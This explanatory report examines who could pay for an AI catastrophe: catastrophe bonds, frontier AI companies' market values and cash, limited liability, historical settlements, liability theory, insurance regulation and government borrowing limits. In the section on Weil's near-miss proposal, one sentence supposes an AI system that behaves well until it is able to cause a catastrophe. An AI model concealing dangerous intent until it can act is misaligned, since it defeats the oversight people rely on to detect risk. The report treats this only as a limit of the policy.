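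Catastrophe bonds have been slow to spread to other risks that people cause. The first to cover terrorism in the United States came in 2026, almost 25 years after the attacks of 11 September, and gave the insurer AXA XL $67.5 million of protection (Evans, 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). Cyber bonds already exist, and the investment manager Man Group believes they can withstand Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). But by early September 2026, no new cyber bonds had been issued that year in the main market for large investors. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to wider conditions in insurance.

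AI bonds would also lack one of the main attractions of catastrophe bonds, that a hurricane has little effect on share prices. An AI disaster could cause technology shares to crash, and investors would then lose money on the bonds just as their other investments fell. AI Frontiers accepts this and suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

That protection could be expensive. Suppose an investor owns $10 million of the bonds and expects a disaster to halve the price of technology shares. To offset losing the full $10 million, the investor would have to bet against $20 million of shares. If there is no disaster and the shares rise by 20 percent in a year, the investor loses $4 million on the bet and receives only $1–1.4 million in premiums, plus interest. If there is a disaster, the bet pays only if the other party can still afford to pay.

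## What a frontier AI company could pay

An AI developer has to pay for any harm its insurers do not cover. After a large accident, that would be most of the bill. OpenAI, for example, reportedly has only $300 million of cover. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) have a combined market value of more than ten times the capital of the world's reinsurers, but victims could collect much less than that.

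### What the companies are worth

| Company | Value ($ billion) | Date | Type of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, owner of Google | 3,463 | Early December 2026 | Market capitalization |
| Microsoft | 3,341 | Early December 2026 | Market capitalization |
| Meta | Below 2,752 | Early December 2026 | Market capitalization |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | About 2,000 | 20 October 2026 | Market capitalization |
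| Anthropic | About 1,630 | 3 December 2026 | Market capitalization |
| OpenAI | 1,250 | November 2026 | Private valuation |

The values for Alphabet and Microsoft come from a ranking in Mint. Amazon came fifth in that ranking at $2.75 trillion, and Meta was outside the top five, so Meta was worth less than Amazon.

xAI has no share price of its own because it merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, as Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) recounts. SpaceX listed its shares in June, and The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* puts its value in October at $2 trillion. Much of that has little to do with xAI's models, since SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and earns most of its AI revenue by renting data centres to other developers.

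Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Two weeks later, it was worth roughly $1.63 trillion at a record share price of $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put its value at about $2 trillion on the first day, even though the share price was lower then. The two articles probably use different share counts. CNA's figures imply 13.3 billion shares and The Korea Times' figures imply about 18 billion, which may include shares that employees and lenders have a right to receive later.

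OpenAI is still private and has postponed its listing to 2027. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* describes the funding round that set its valuation. The round eventually raised $15 billion, about 1 percent of that valuation. The valuation applies the price of the few shares sold in the round to all the others.

### Cash, book equity and cash flow

The older companies' annual reports show how much smaller their cash and book equity (the equity in their accounts) are than their market value.

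| $ billion | Alphabet, 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and easily sold investments | 127 | 95 | 82 |
| Book equity | 415 | 343 | 217 |
| Cash flow after capital spending | 73 | 72 | 44 |

Alphabet's book equity was about an eighth of its later market capitalization, and its cash was less than a twenty-fifth. Cash flow has probably worsened since. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported that investors were losing patience with big technology companies because their spending on AI was turning cash flows negative (*Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*).

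Anthropic has an unusual amount of cash for its size. It had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). In November, Anthropic's listing and a private share sale raised another $107 billion, though part of that went to any existing shareholders who sold in the listing.

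Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 look much worse than its cash flow. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts cash flow for the half-year at a positive $3.9 billion. Because the notes counted as debts, they lowered Anthropic's book equity (assets minus liabilities), so its book equity at the end of June is a poor guide to what it could pay.

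Anthropic's commitments to others are the bigger problem for a future victim. Its contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could cost up to $807 billion, six times its cash in June, although it can cancel some of them.

OpenAI does not publish full accounts, but it told investors that it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. SpaceX made a profit of $4.4 billion in the same quarter, but its capital spending of $19.6 billion exceeded its revenue of $14.6 billion, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Both companies would need outside money to pay a large award.

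### Why market capitalization is not a fund

On 3 December, Anthropic's market capitalization rose by about $140 billion, but Anthropic received no cash from the rise, because people who buy existing shares pay the shareholders who sell them. A company gets cash from its shares only by selling new ones, and after a catastrophe it would have to accept whatever price investors were then willing to pay.

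The price also comes from trades in a small fraction of the shares. Anthropic's listing covered 980 million shares, 5 to 7 percent of the total depending on how one counts. If the other owners all tried to sell, they would get far less than the latest price.

The six values in the first table add up to between $11.7 trillion and $14.4 trillion, but this counts some wealth twice. Alphabet and Microsoft both own shares in Anthropic, so their values include part of Anthropic's. SpaceX and Google rent data centres to Anthropic and would lose a large customer if it failed.

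Market values can also fall quickly. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, was worth nearly $5.7 trillion in early October 2026. By the morning of 20 November it was worth $3.41 trillion, about 41 percent below its peak, according to Asianet Newsable. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that the shares were down roughly 35 percent by 12 November, which confirms most of the fall. Nvidia's chief executive resigned that day after a scandal, and CBS News' *Nvidia on track to lose more than $700 billion in value* attributes that week's losses to it. Investors were already worried that spending on AI would not pay off.

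Nvidia's shareholders lost $2.3 trillion in about seven weeks, nearly three times Aon's estimate of the world's reinsurance capital. There had been no catastrophe, and the company's quarterly revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's shares were just as unstable. They fell 36 percent from their high on the first day of trading to their low six days later, then set a record the following week.

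### What would be left for the victims

The most that victims can recover is the value of the business after the event, minus the claims that rank ahead of theirs. If the damages are H, the business was worth V before the event, it loses a fraction f of that value, and S is the total of the claims that rank ahead, then

most the victims can recover = (1 − f) × V − S, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of H

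V is the value of the whole business to lenders and shareholders combined. Suppose V is $3.4 trillion, close to Alphabet's market capitalization, and the company owes $100 billion to lenders with first claim on its assets.

| $ billion | No fall in value | Fall of 40% | Fall of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the business | 3,400 | 2,040 | 680 |
| Claims that rank ahead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Most the victims can recover | 3,300 | 1,940 | 580 |

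A fall of 97 percent would leave nothing. The fraction f should exclude the damages themselves. Share prices fall after an accident partly because investors expect the company to pay the victims, so including that part of the fall in f would subtract the damages twice and make the company look poorer than it is.

In the United States, people with ordinary damages claims usually rank equally with suppliers and unsecured lenders. Suppose an AI developer has to stop operating and has only $200 billion in cash left. Suppliers claim $300 billion for broken computing contracts, and victims claim $500 billion. Everyone gets 25 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $125 billion. Suppliers would normally claim less than the full price of the contracts because they could rent the computers to somebody else, but after an AI catastrophe few customers might want them.

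How far the value would fall depends on what else the company sells. If governments banned the companies' most capable models, Alphabet would still have its search engine and advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have little except cash. Anthropic's market capitalization in December was about 24 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of its value depended on sales it had not yet made.

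Even the $1.94 trillion in the table could not reach victims quickly, because no buyer has that much cash. Victims would probably have to accept stock in the company or part of its future earnings.

### Limited liability and subsidiaries

Anthropic's seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. A large enough damages award could make the stake worthless, but limited liability normally prevents victims from taking the founders' other wealth. It also protects companies that own shares. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, but that alone would not make Microsoft responsible for OpenAI's debts.

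Limited liability also protects parent companies, because they are shareholders in their subsidiaries. If a subsidiary has $5 billion in assets and owes $50 billion, its creditors may get only the $5 billion, however rich its parent is. US courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts (called "piercing the corporate veil"), but rarely unless the owners have used the company for fraud or treated its money as their own.

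A parent company can still be liable for what it did itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about chemical pollution, the US Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it controls a subsidiary, but is liable if it ran the polluting plant. For AI, liability could therefore depend largely on which company trained and operated the model. If xAI is still a separate subsidiary, people xAI harms might have no claim on SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Victims of a Google model would be in a better position, because Google itself holds most of Alphabet's value.

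### What companies have paid in practice

| Company | Harm | Cost | Where most of the money came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | About $65 billion | Asset sales and later earnings |
| PG&E | California wildfires, mainly 2017 and 2018 | $25.5 billion in settlements | Borrowing, new shares and insurance |
| TEPCO | Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | ¥21.5 trillion (about $190 billion), estimated in 2016 | Government support and electricity customers |
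| Four US tobacco companies | Illness caused by smoking | At least $206 billion over 25 years | Higher cigarette prices |

BP paid about $65 billion for the Deepwater Horizon disaster without going bankrupt or needing a government rescue. The disaster killed 11 workers and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months, and BP's shares lost about half their value in ten weeks. The eventual cost was nearly two-thirds of the $102 billion of equity that BP had reported for the end of 2009, but BP had years to pay. It promised $20 billion to a compensation fund in instalments, suspended its dividend, sold oil fields, and later agreed to pay federal and state governments over more than 15 years. BP also waived a US legal limit, then $75 million, on an offshore operator's liability for damages other than clean-up costs. A company under less political pressure might have used that limit.

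A company's market capitalization after a disaster can understate how much it can pay, as well as overstate it. When PG&E, a Californian electricity and gas company, announced in mid-January 2019 that it would file for bankruptcy, its shares had fallen by nearly 90 percent and its market capitalization was about $4 billion. It later settled wildfire claims for $25.5 billion. Investors had already subtracted the claims from the share price, and the business itself was still valuable because millions of people had to keep buying its electricity.

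The settlement set aside $13.5 billion for individual fire victims, half of it in PG&E shares, so their compensation depended partly on the share price of the company that had caused the fires. The shares were worth less than their assumed value in the settlement, and by 2024 the trust that managed the money was paying about 70 percent of the amounts it had approved.

TEPCO, the Japanese utility that ran the Fukushima plant, had net assets of about ¥2.5 trillion before the accident. The accident's estimated cost was more than eight times that. Japan's government kept TEPCO in business by setting up a body to supply it with cash and, in 2012, taking control of the company. TEPCO and other utilities are supposed to repay much of the money over decades.

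In 1998 the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 US states $206 billion over 25 years, mainly for the cost of treating sick smokers. If paid in equal yearly amounts of $8.24 billion, that was worth about $96 billion in 1998 at an interest rate of 7 percent. The companies did not need to have that much money, because they raised the wholesale price of cigarettes by 45 cents a pack on the day of the settlement, so smokers paid for much of it. The payments continue after the first 25 years and rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, which gives the states a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

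An AI developer could pay in a similar way if it were allowed to keep selling its products. Such a settlement would be worth very little if governments shut the developer down or the catastrophe had ruined its customers. The tobacco settlement, the largest of these costs, was only about a tenth of the $1.94 trillion that the formula gives for a $3.4 trillion company after a 40 percent fall, and four companies shared it over decades. Nobody has tested whether victims could collect $1.94 trillion from one company.

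### The judgment-proof problem

Limits on what a company can pay also affect how careful it is. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can lose at most its assets has no financial reason to care whether the harm it causes equals those assets or is a thousand times larger.

Suppose a company spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes harm H. The best amount for society is the x that minimizes

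x + p(x) × H

A company with assets A, which must pay for any harm it causes, instead minimizes

x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose p(x) = 0.001/x, where x is spending in billions of dollars. Spending $1 billion leaves a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, and spending $10 billion leaves a 0.01 percent chance. The best amount to spend is √(0.001L), where L is the loss in billions of dollars. The numbers below are invented, with a harm of $100 trillion and a company worth $1 trillion.

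| | Best for society | Best for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss taken into account | $100 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Spending on safety | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of disaster | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The company spends a tenth of the right amount and is ten times as likely to cause the disaster. It would not choose to insure against the full $100 trillion loss either. At a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, that insurance would cost at least $100 billion and reduce the owners' expected loss by only $1 billion.

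Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. The company in the example could avoid liability by spending the required $10 billion on safety. But ignoring the rule would cost it only $2 billion ($1 billion for safety and $1 billion in expected losses). It would obey only if it had at least $25 trillion to lose, a quarter of the harm. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, it would need the full $100 trillion to lose before it took enough care.

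The model assumes that owners care only about money. But the people who run an AI company would also suffer in a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity, and most of them presumably want to avoid one for other reasons too. This weakens Shavell's conclusion but does not overturn it, because an executive who considers only the danger to their own family still ignores the danger to almost everyone else. Executives who think a disaster is very unlikely will also spend too little on preventing it, whatever their motives.

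### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Courts cannot collect $100 trillion after a catastrophe, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes collecting some of it earlier. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for strict liability for harm from advanced AI and for compulsory insurance. He also argues that when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a much larger one, courts should award punitive damages, which are money on top of the victim's actual losses.

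If there were 1,000 such near misses for every $100 trillion catastrophe, charging $100 billion in punitive damages for each near miss would make developers pay, on average, for the whole risk. A trillion-dollar company could afford that once or twice, and would have a strong reason to prevent near misses. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each would have to be $10 trillion, and the company would again be unable to pay. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that cause many near misses before a catastrophe. It would do little about an AI system that behaved well until it was able to cause one.

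The law is another obstacle. US courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the actual losses would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $10 million of damage, the award would have to be 10,000 times the loss. Somebody would also have to estimate how close each accident came to catastrophe, and that estimate would determine nearly all of the award.

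Critics of strict liability also worry that it would discourage useful products. A developer shares the benefit of a new model with customers and the public, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might not release a model that does more good than harm. Weil's approach appeals more to people who think the possible harm is far larger than those lost benefits.

### Insurers as private regulators

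Compulsory insurance might make companies more careful even if it could not pay for the worst outcomes. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), this should happen when insurers' efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. Moral hazard is the carelessness that insurance on its own encourages because somebody else bears the loss. Insurers can reduce harm by inspecting their customers, charging more for risky behaviour, refusing to cover some activities and paying for safety research.

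The extra capital would add very little to this effect. Suppose the trillion-dollar company in the example buys $50 billion of cover. Even if the insurer and the company acted as one, they would have $1.05 trillion at stake instead of $1 trillion, and would spend only about 2.5 percent more on safety. Like the company, an insurer can't pay in full if the harm is large enough.

Trout's case therefore depends on the other reasons AI companies might take too little care. They are racing for customers, they tend to be overconfident, and each would pay the full cost of safety research that also helps its competitors. An insurer that covers every major developer benefits from that research no matter which developer does it.

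To get this benefit, Trout recommends that governments make the few largest developers buy catastrophe cover from one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual. The rule would ban pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their own parent. Trout says Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way. A captive gets its money from its parent, so it adds no outside capital, and it cannot overrule the parent's managers.

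Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer, mainly because of how insurers handled cyberattacks. Insurers sometimes found it cheaper to reduce the chance of a lawsuit than the chance of an attack. After a breach, some supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. The company was then less able to prevent the next breach. Trout accepts that this happened and wants laws that require disclosure and remove the need to prove negligence, so that insurers would gain less from hiding mistakes.

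Insurers may also be unable to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one while the technology changes so quickly. Trout replies that even crude prices would help if they rose with the amount of risky activity. But such prices would slow careful and careless developers equally, and give neither a reason to become safer.

The best evidence for Trout's view comes from US nuclear power, where insurers rate and inspect plants and serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%. But government inspectors also supervised these plants throughout, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement the insurers caused.

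## What a government could pay

When a company and its insurers run out of money, a government often pays much of the rest, as Japan's did after the Fukushima accident. A government can usually pay more than any company because it can tax everyone in the country and borrow against future taxes. But a catastrophe reduces what people can pay in tax, and may also make lenders less willing to lend to the government.

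### Taxing, borrowing and creating money

A government can raise money by taxing residents, borrowing, or having its central bank create it. Taxes take money from residents immediately. When the government borrows, it gets money from lenders and later taxes residents to repay them. To create money, the central bank buys the government's bonds with new money, which the government then spends.

Creating money does not create goods. Suppose a country produces 1,000 units of goods a year and its people have $1,000 to spend on them, so each unit costs $1. The government then creates $250 and spends it on disaster relief. There is now $1,250 to buy the same 1,000 units, so the price rises to $1.25. The government gets 200 units and everyone else gets 800, as if it had taxed them 20 percent.

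In a recession, government spending can raise output by putting unemployed people to work. But spending borrowed money would do this too, and a catastrophe that killed workers or destroyed factories would leave less idle capacity to use.

A government whose debts are in its own currency can always pay the amount it promised, but it cannot guarantee what that money will buy. Countries that use the euro lack even this option, because none of them can create euros on its own. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that governments might press central banks to accommodate more borrowing or tolerate higher inflation, according to El Cronista's *Las principales economías se encaminan hacia los mayores déficits presupuestarios* (2026).

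### A simple limit on debt

Fiscal space is the further debt a government can take on before lenders stop lending at rates it can bear. A simple estimate uses the primary surplus, which is what a government collects minus what it spends on everything except interest. The calculation needs four quantities:

- D, the government's debt as a share of GDP
- s, its primary surplus as a share of GDP
- r, the interest rate on its debt
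- g, the growth rate of GDP, including inflation

Over a year, interest adds r × D to the debt and the surplus takes away s. Growth lowers the ratio of debt to GDP by about g × D. For small values of r and g,

change in D = (r − g) × D − s

The ratio stays constant when this change is zero, which gives

D = s / (r − g)

A government that can permanently raise its surplus by 3 percent of GDP can support additional debt of 200 percent of GDP if the interest rate is 1.5 points above the growth rate. If the gap is 3 points, it can support only 100 percent.

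*Big economies, bigger bills* (Pereira 2026) gives the IMF's figure of $32.6 trillion for US GDP in 2026, so the two results would be about $65 trillion and $33 trillion for the United States. It also reports that the yield on ten-year US government bonds peaked at 5.31 percent. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, has expected long-run growth of a little under 4 percent a year including inflation, so a gap of 1.5 points between the yield and growth is realistic.

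An extra surplus of 3 percent of GDP is much less realistic. It would permanently cost US taxpayers, or people who depend on public spending, about $1 trillion a year. The United States also has a large deficit to close first. IMF staff estimate that it needs tax rises or spending cuts worth about 4 percent of GDP just to put its debt ratio on a downward path, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Staff Urges U.S. Fiscal Changes Equal to 4% of GDP* (2026). Together, the two changes would total 7 percent of GDP, or $2.3 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of what US federal, state and local governments now collect.

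### What a catastrophe does to the limit

A catastrophe can worsen every term in the formula. Tax revenue falls and emergency spending rises, so the surplus shrinks. Lenders may demand a higher interest rate just as growth slows. GDP also falls, so the same percentage of it is less money. In the invented example below, a government has debts of 100 before the event, and the economy shrinks by a fifth.

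| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 80 |
| Largest surplus the government can sustain | 4.5% of GDP | 3.5% of GDP |
| Interest rate minus growth rate | 1.5 points | 4 points |
| Debt it can support, as a share of GDP | 300% | 87.5% |
| Debt it can support, as an amount | 300 | 70 |
| Existing debt | 100 | 100 |
| Room for more | 200 | None (30 over the limit) |

Before the event, the government seemed able to borrow another 200, but afterward it cannot support even its existing debt. The wider gap between interest and growth causes most of the fall in the debt it can support. If the gap had stayed at 1.5 points, the government could still support debt of about 187, even with a smaller surplus and a smaller economy.

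The fall would be more gradual in practice, because a higher interest rate affects old debt only when the government refinances it. But several governments have been borrowing for shorter periods, so higher rates now affect their budgets sooner, according to Anews' *IMF warns rising borrowing costs intensify global debt pressures* (2026). Growth can be fast for a few years after a disaster while people rebuild, though this raises the limit much less than permanently faster growth would.

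Interest rates can fall in a crisis. In 2008 and again in 2020, frightened investors bought US government bonds for safety, which let the US government borrow more cheaply. It may get less of this help next time. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026) describes a decline in the premium that investors pay for the safety of US bonds. Investors could also move their money elsewhere if a catastrophe did most of its damage in the United States and other places were safer.

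### When growth exceeds interest

The formula sets no limit when the growth rate exceeds the interest rate. A government can then run a primary deficit every year and its debt will still settle at a stable share of GDP. If growth is 2.5 percentage points above the interest rate, a permanent primary deficit of 5 percent of GDP leads to debt of 200 percent of GDP. In *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* (2019), the economist Olivier Blanchard pointed out that growth had usually exceeded interest in the United States, and argued that public debt might cost less than most people assumed.

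For the world as a whole, growth still seems to exceed the average interest rate on government debt. Anews reports an IMF estimate that a primary deficit of about 2.6 percent of GDP would keep the world's debt ratio stable in 2026. With government debt at roughly 95 percent of GDP, this implies a gap of nearly 3 points between growth and the interest rate. The actual primary deficit is about 3.3 percent, so the debt ratio is still rising.

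But that average includes bonds that governments sold when interest rates were very low. A government that had to raise trillions of dollars after a catastrophe would pay the current rate. *IWF warnt vor steigenden Kosten der Staatsverschuldung* (Bentzien, 2026) reports the IMF's finding that interest on new debt is higher than expected growth in a growing number of countries. Heavy borrowing can also push the rate up, so a gap that is favourable on today's debt may not remain favourable after another $50 trillion of borrowing.

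In *Fiscal Fatigue, Fiscal Space and Debt Sustainability in Advanced Economies* (2013), Atish Ghosh, Jonathan Ostry and colleagues looked for a debt limit in the behavior of 23 governments from 1970 to 2007. Governments raised their primary surpluses as debt grew, but the response weakened once debt was around 90 to 100 percent of GDP, and at about 150 percent surpluses began to fall. They called this fiscal fatigue: voters will accept only so many tax rises and spending cuts, while the interest bill keeps growing with the debt. Beyond some point, no surplus the government is likely to run can keep up with the interest, and lenders who foresee this refuse to lend.

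An earlier version of this work, *Fiscal Space* (2010), put the debt limit for most countries between roughly 150 and 250 percent of GDP. It found that Greece, Italy, Japan and Portugal had the least room for more debt. Greece had already needed a rescue and Portugal needed one the next year, which supports the method. But Japan's debt has been above 200 percent of GDP most of the time since, and Japan still borrows easily, mostly from its own citizens and central bank. The estimates are also based on how governments acted during several decades of peace, and a government might raise taxes much further in an emergency that its voters thought threatened their survival.

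In *When Does Federal Debt Reach Unsustainable Levels?* (2023), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a more recent estimate for the United States. It put the most that the federal government could owe to the public at about 200 percent of GDP under favourable assumptions, and thought 175 percent more plausible. Both figures assume that investors continue to believe a future government will fix its finances. EconoTimes reports that this debt is 101 percent of GDP in 2026, which leaves room for another 74 to 99 percent of GDP, or about $24–32 trillion. That is 30 to 40 times Aon's estimate of the world's reinsurance capital. The estimate is for an undamaged economy, however, and the CBO expects the debt to reach 120 percent of GDP by 2036, which would leave less room.

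### What governments owe and own

| 2026 | GDP ($ trillion) | Government debt (% of GDP) | Government debt ($ trillion) | Deficit (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.6 | 126.8 | 41 | 8.5 |
| China | About 20.7 | 106.9 | 22 | 8.2 |
| Euro area | About 18 | 87.8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| World | 126.3 | 94.6 | 119 | 5.2 |

Pereira reports the IMF's October 2026 debt ratios for the United States and the world, and the US deficit is El Cronista's October figure. The other ratios come from the IMF's April forecasts. World GDP comes from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and China's GDP comes from an older projection in Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026*. Euro area GDP is a rough conversion from euros.

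These debts include what state and local governments owe, so the US figure is higher than the federal debt in the Penn Wharton estimate. The IMF warns that the table's figure for China uses a narrower measure of debt than its staff use in their yearly report on the country. China's actual debt is probably higher, because local governments have borrowed heavily through companies they own.

A government with a low debt ratio can still have little room to borrow. In low-income countries, government debt averages about 47 percent of GDP, but Anews reports that interest takes more than 15 percent of their tax revenue. Ada Derana Biz's *IMF sounds alarm about high global public debt* explains that rich countries can carry more debt because they have large, active markets for their bonds and more policy choices. It also cites IMF research that found countries with more fiscal space were better at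 protecting jobs and output after a severe shock combined with a financial crisis.

The largest economies have less and less room to borrow and spend. According to Newsbeast's *Το ΔΝΤ προβλέπει ταχεία μείωση του δημόσιου χρέους της Ελλάδας* (2026), the IMF forecast in October that US debt would reach 145 percent of GDP by 2031, up from its April forecast of 142 percent. US interest payments could take 5.7 percent of GDP in 2031, about as much as the country's public pensions. In the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor Report Annual Meetings, 2026* (2026), Rodrigo Valdés, who runs its fiscal department, said a proper response to these risks was "largely absent in many countries".

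Governments also own a great deal. The IMF's *Managing Public Wealth* (2018) added up the assets and liabilities of 31 countries' public sectors, including central banks and state-owned companies. The assets were worth $101 trillion, or 219 percent of the countries' combined GDP, and the liabilities, including pensions owed to public employees, were 198 percent. That left a net worth of only about 21 percent of GDP. Much of what governments own, such as roads, schools and oil still underground, is hard to turn into cash, and few buyers could afford it after a catastrophe.

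Net worth is a poor guide to what a government can pay, although it is a good one for a company. The US federal government reported assets of $5.7 trillion and liabilities of $45.5 trillion in 2024. A company with those accounts would be bankrupt, but the US government can still borrow because it can tax incomes and, if it chooses, private wealth, neither of which appears on its balance sheet.

### How much governments have raised in emergencies

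| Emergency | Whose debt | Before (% of GDP) | After (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | US federal government | 42 (1941) | 106 (1946) |
| Financial crisis | Advanced economies | About 72 (2007) | About 102 (2011) |
| COVID-19 | All governments | 82 (2019) | 97 (2020) |
| COVID-19 | United States | 109 (2019) | 133 (2020) |

The wartime row counts only debt that the public held, and the others count all government debt.

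The United States raised more money, relative to its economy, in the Second World War than at any other time. Military spending peaked at more than a third of GDP, which would be nearly $12 trillion a year today. Taxes covered less than half of federal spending, and the government borrowed most of the rest. The table understates this borrowing because GDP rose by about three-quarters over the same years. The government took on about $190 billion in new debt, or one and a half times GDP in 1941. The same multiple of today's GDP would be $49 trillion.

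Conditions were unusually favourable for borrowing on that scale. There was hardly any fighting on the US mainland, and factories that had stood idle in the 1930s returned to full production. The government rationed goods and controlled prices, which left people with little to spend their wages on except war bonds. The central bank kept the interest rate on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5 percent. After the war, inflation reduced the value of the bonds, so bondholders bore part of the cost. Britain suffered far more damage. It ended the war with debts of about 250 percent of GDP and needed a large US loan, which it finished repaying in 2006.

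A guarantee can cost a government far more than it expects. In September 2008, Ireland guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts, more than twice its GDP, hoping that the guarantee would calm lenders and never cost anything. Rescuing the banks cost about 40 percent of GDP. By late 2010 Ireland could no longer borrow at a rate it could afford, and the IMF and other European governments had to lend it money. In the United States, Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue banks and other companies, but the Treasury spent only about $440 billion and got nearly all of it back. In most countries, lost tax revenue and the cost of the recession added more to government debt than the bank rescues did.

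Governments' largest peacetime financial response was to COVID-19. By late 2021, they had announced about $17 trillion of support, according to an IMF count, nearly 400 times what insurers paid. About $11 trillion of the support was spending and tax relief, and the rest was loans, guarantees and similar help. The IMF's figures for debt and GDP imply that the world's governments owed about $11 trillion more at the end of 2020 than a year earlier.

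The US government's pandemic relief laws cost about $5 trillion. Borrowing that much at the ten-year interest rate of late 2020, about 0.9 percent, would cost $45 billion a year in interest. At this year's peak rate of 5.31 percent, it would cost $266 billion a year. Governments facing a new catastrophe would also start with more debt than they had in 2019. The IMF expects global government debt to pass 100 percent of GDP by 2029, the highest level since the aftermath of the Second World War, according to The News International's *Government debt grows as IMF warns against fuel subsidies*.

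A contingent liability is a payment that a government will owe only if some event happens, such as a bank failure or an earthquake. In *The Fiscal Costs of Contingent Liabilities* (2016), Elva Bova and colleagues at the IMF collected cases from 80 countries between 1990 and 2014. The average cost was 6 percent of GDP, which would be about $2 trillion for the United States today. The largest bank rescues cost 40 percent of GDP or more, which would be at least $13 trillion for the United States. Natural disasters cost governments about 1.6 percent of GDP on average.

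Bova and colleagues also found that these liabilities tend to come due together, often when growth is already falling. Adding up their average costs would therefore understate what a government might have to pay in a bad year. The IMF tries to allow for bad years by estimating "debt-at-risk", the level debt could reach in an unusually adverse case. Its estimate for the world three years ahead is about 117 percent of GDP, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. That is about 17 points, or more than $20 trillion, above the IMF's central forecast for 2029. But like insurers' models, the estimate relies on past experience, which includes no catastrophe much worse than COVID-19.

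### Promises with a ceiling

The US government has already made promises, capped by Congress, about two kinds of catastrophe that private insurers were reluctant to cover: nuclear accidents and terrorism.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers accidents at nuclear power plants. At first, the government promised up to $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. A plant's owner must now buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large US power reactor must help pay.

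| Part of the loss | Who pays | Most they pay |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Next $15.8 billion | All reactor owners | About $166 million per reactor |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No set amount |

The amount per reactor is $158 million plus a 5 percent surcharge, and the total is based on 95 reactors. Owners pay no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full sum. An accident as expensive as Fukushima, at about $190 billion, would cost nearly twelve times the ceiling. Congress has promised to consider whatever further action is needed, but the law does not require it to pay. Congress renewed the law in 2024 through the end of 2065.

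One advantage of this arrangement over ordinary insurance is that owners have a reason to watch each other, because each can lose money from another's accident. It also needs very little capital in advance, but it works only if the rest of the industry can still pay after an accident. If the public turned against nuclear power and governments closed every plant, the owners might struggle to find the money.

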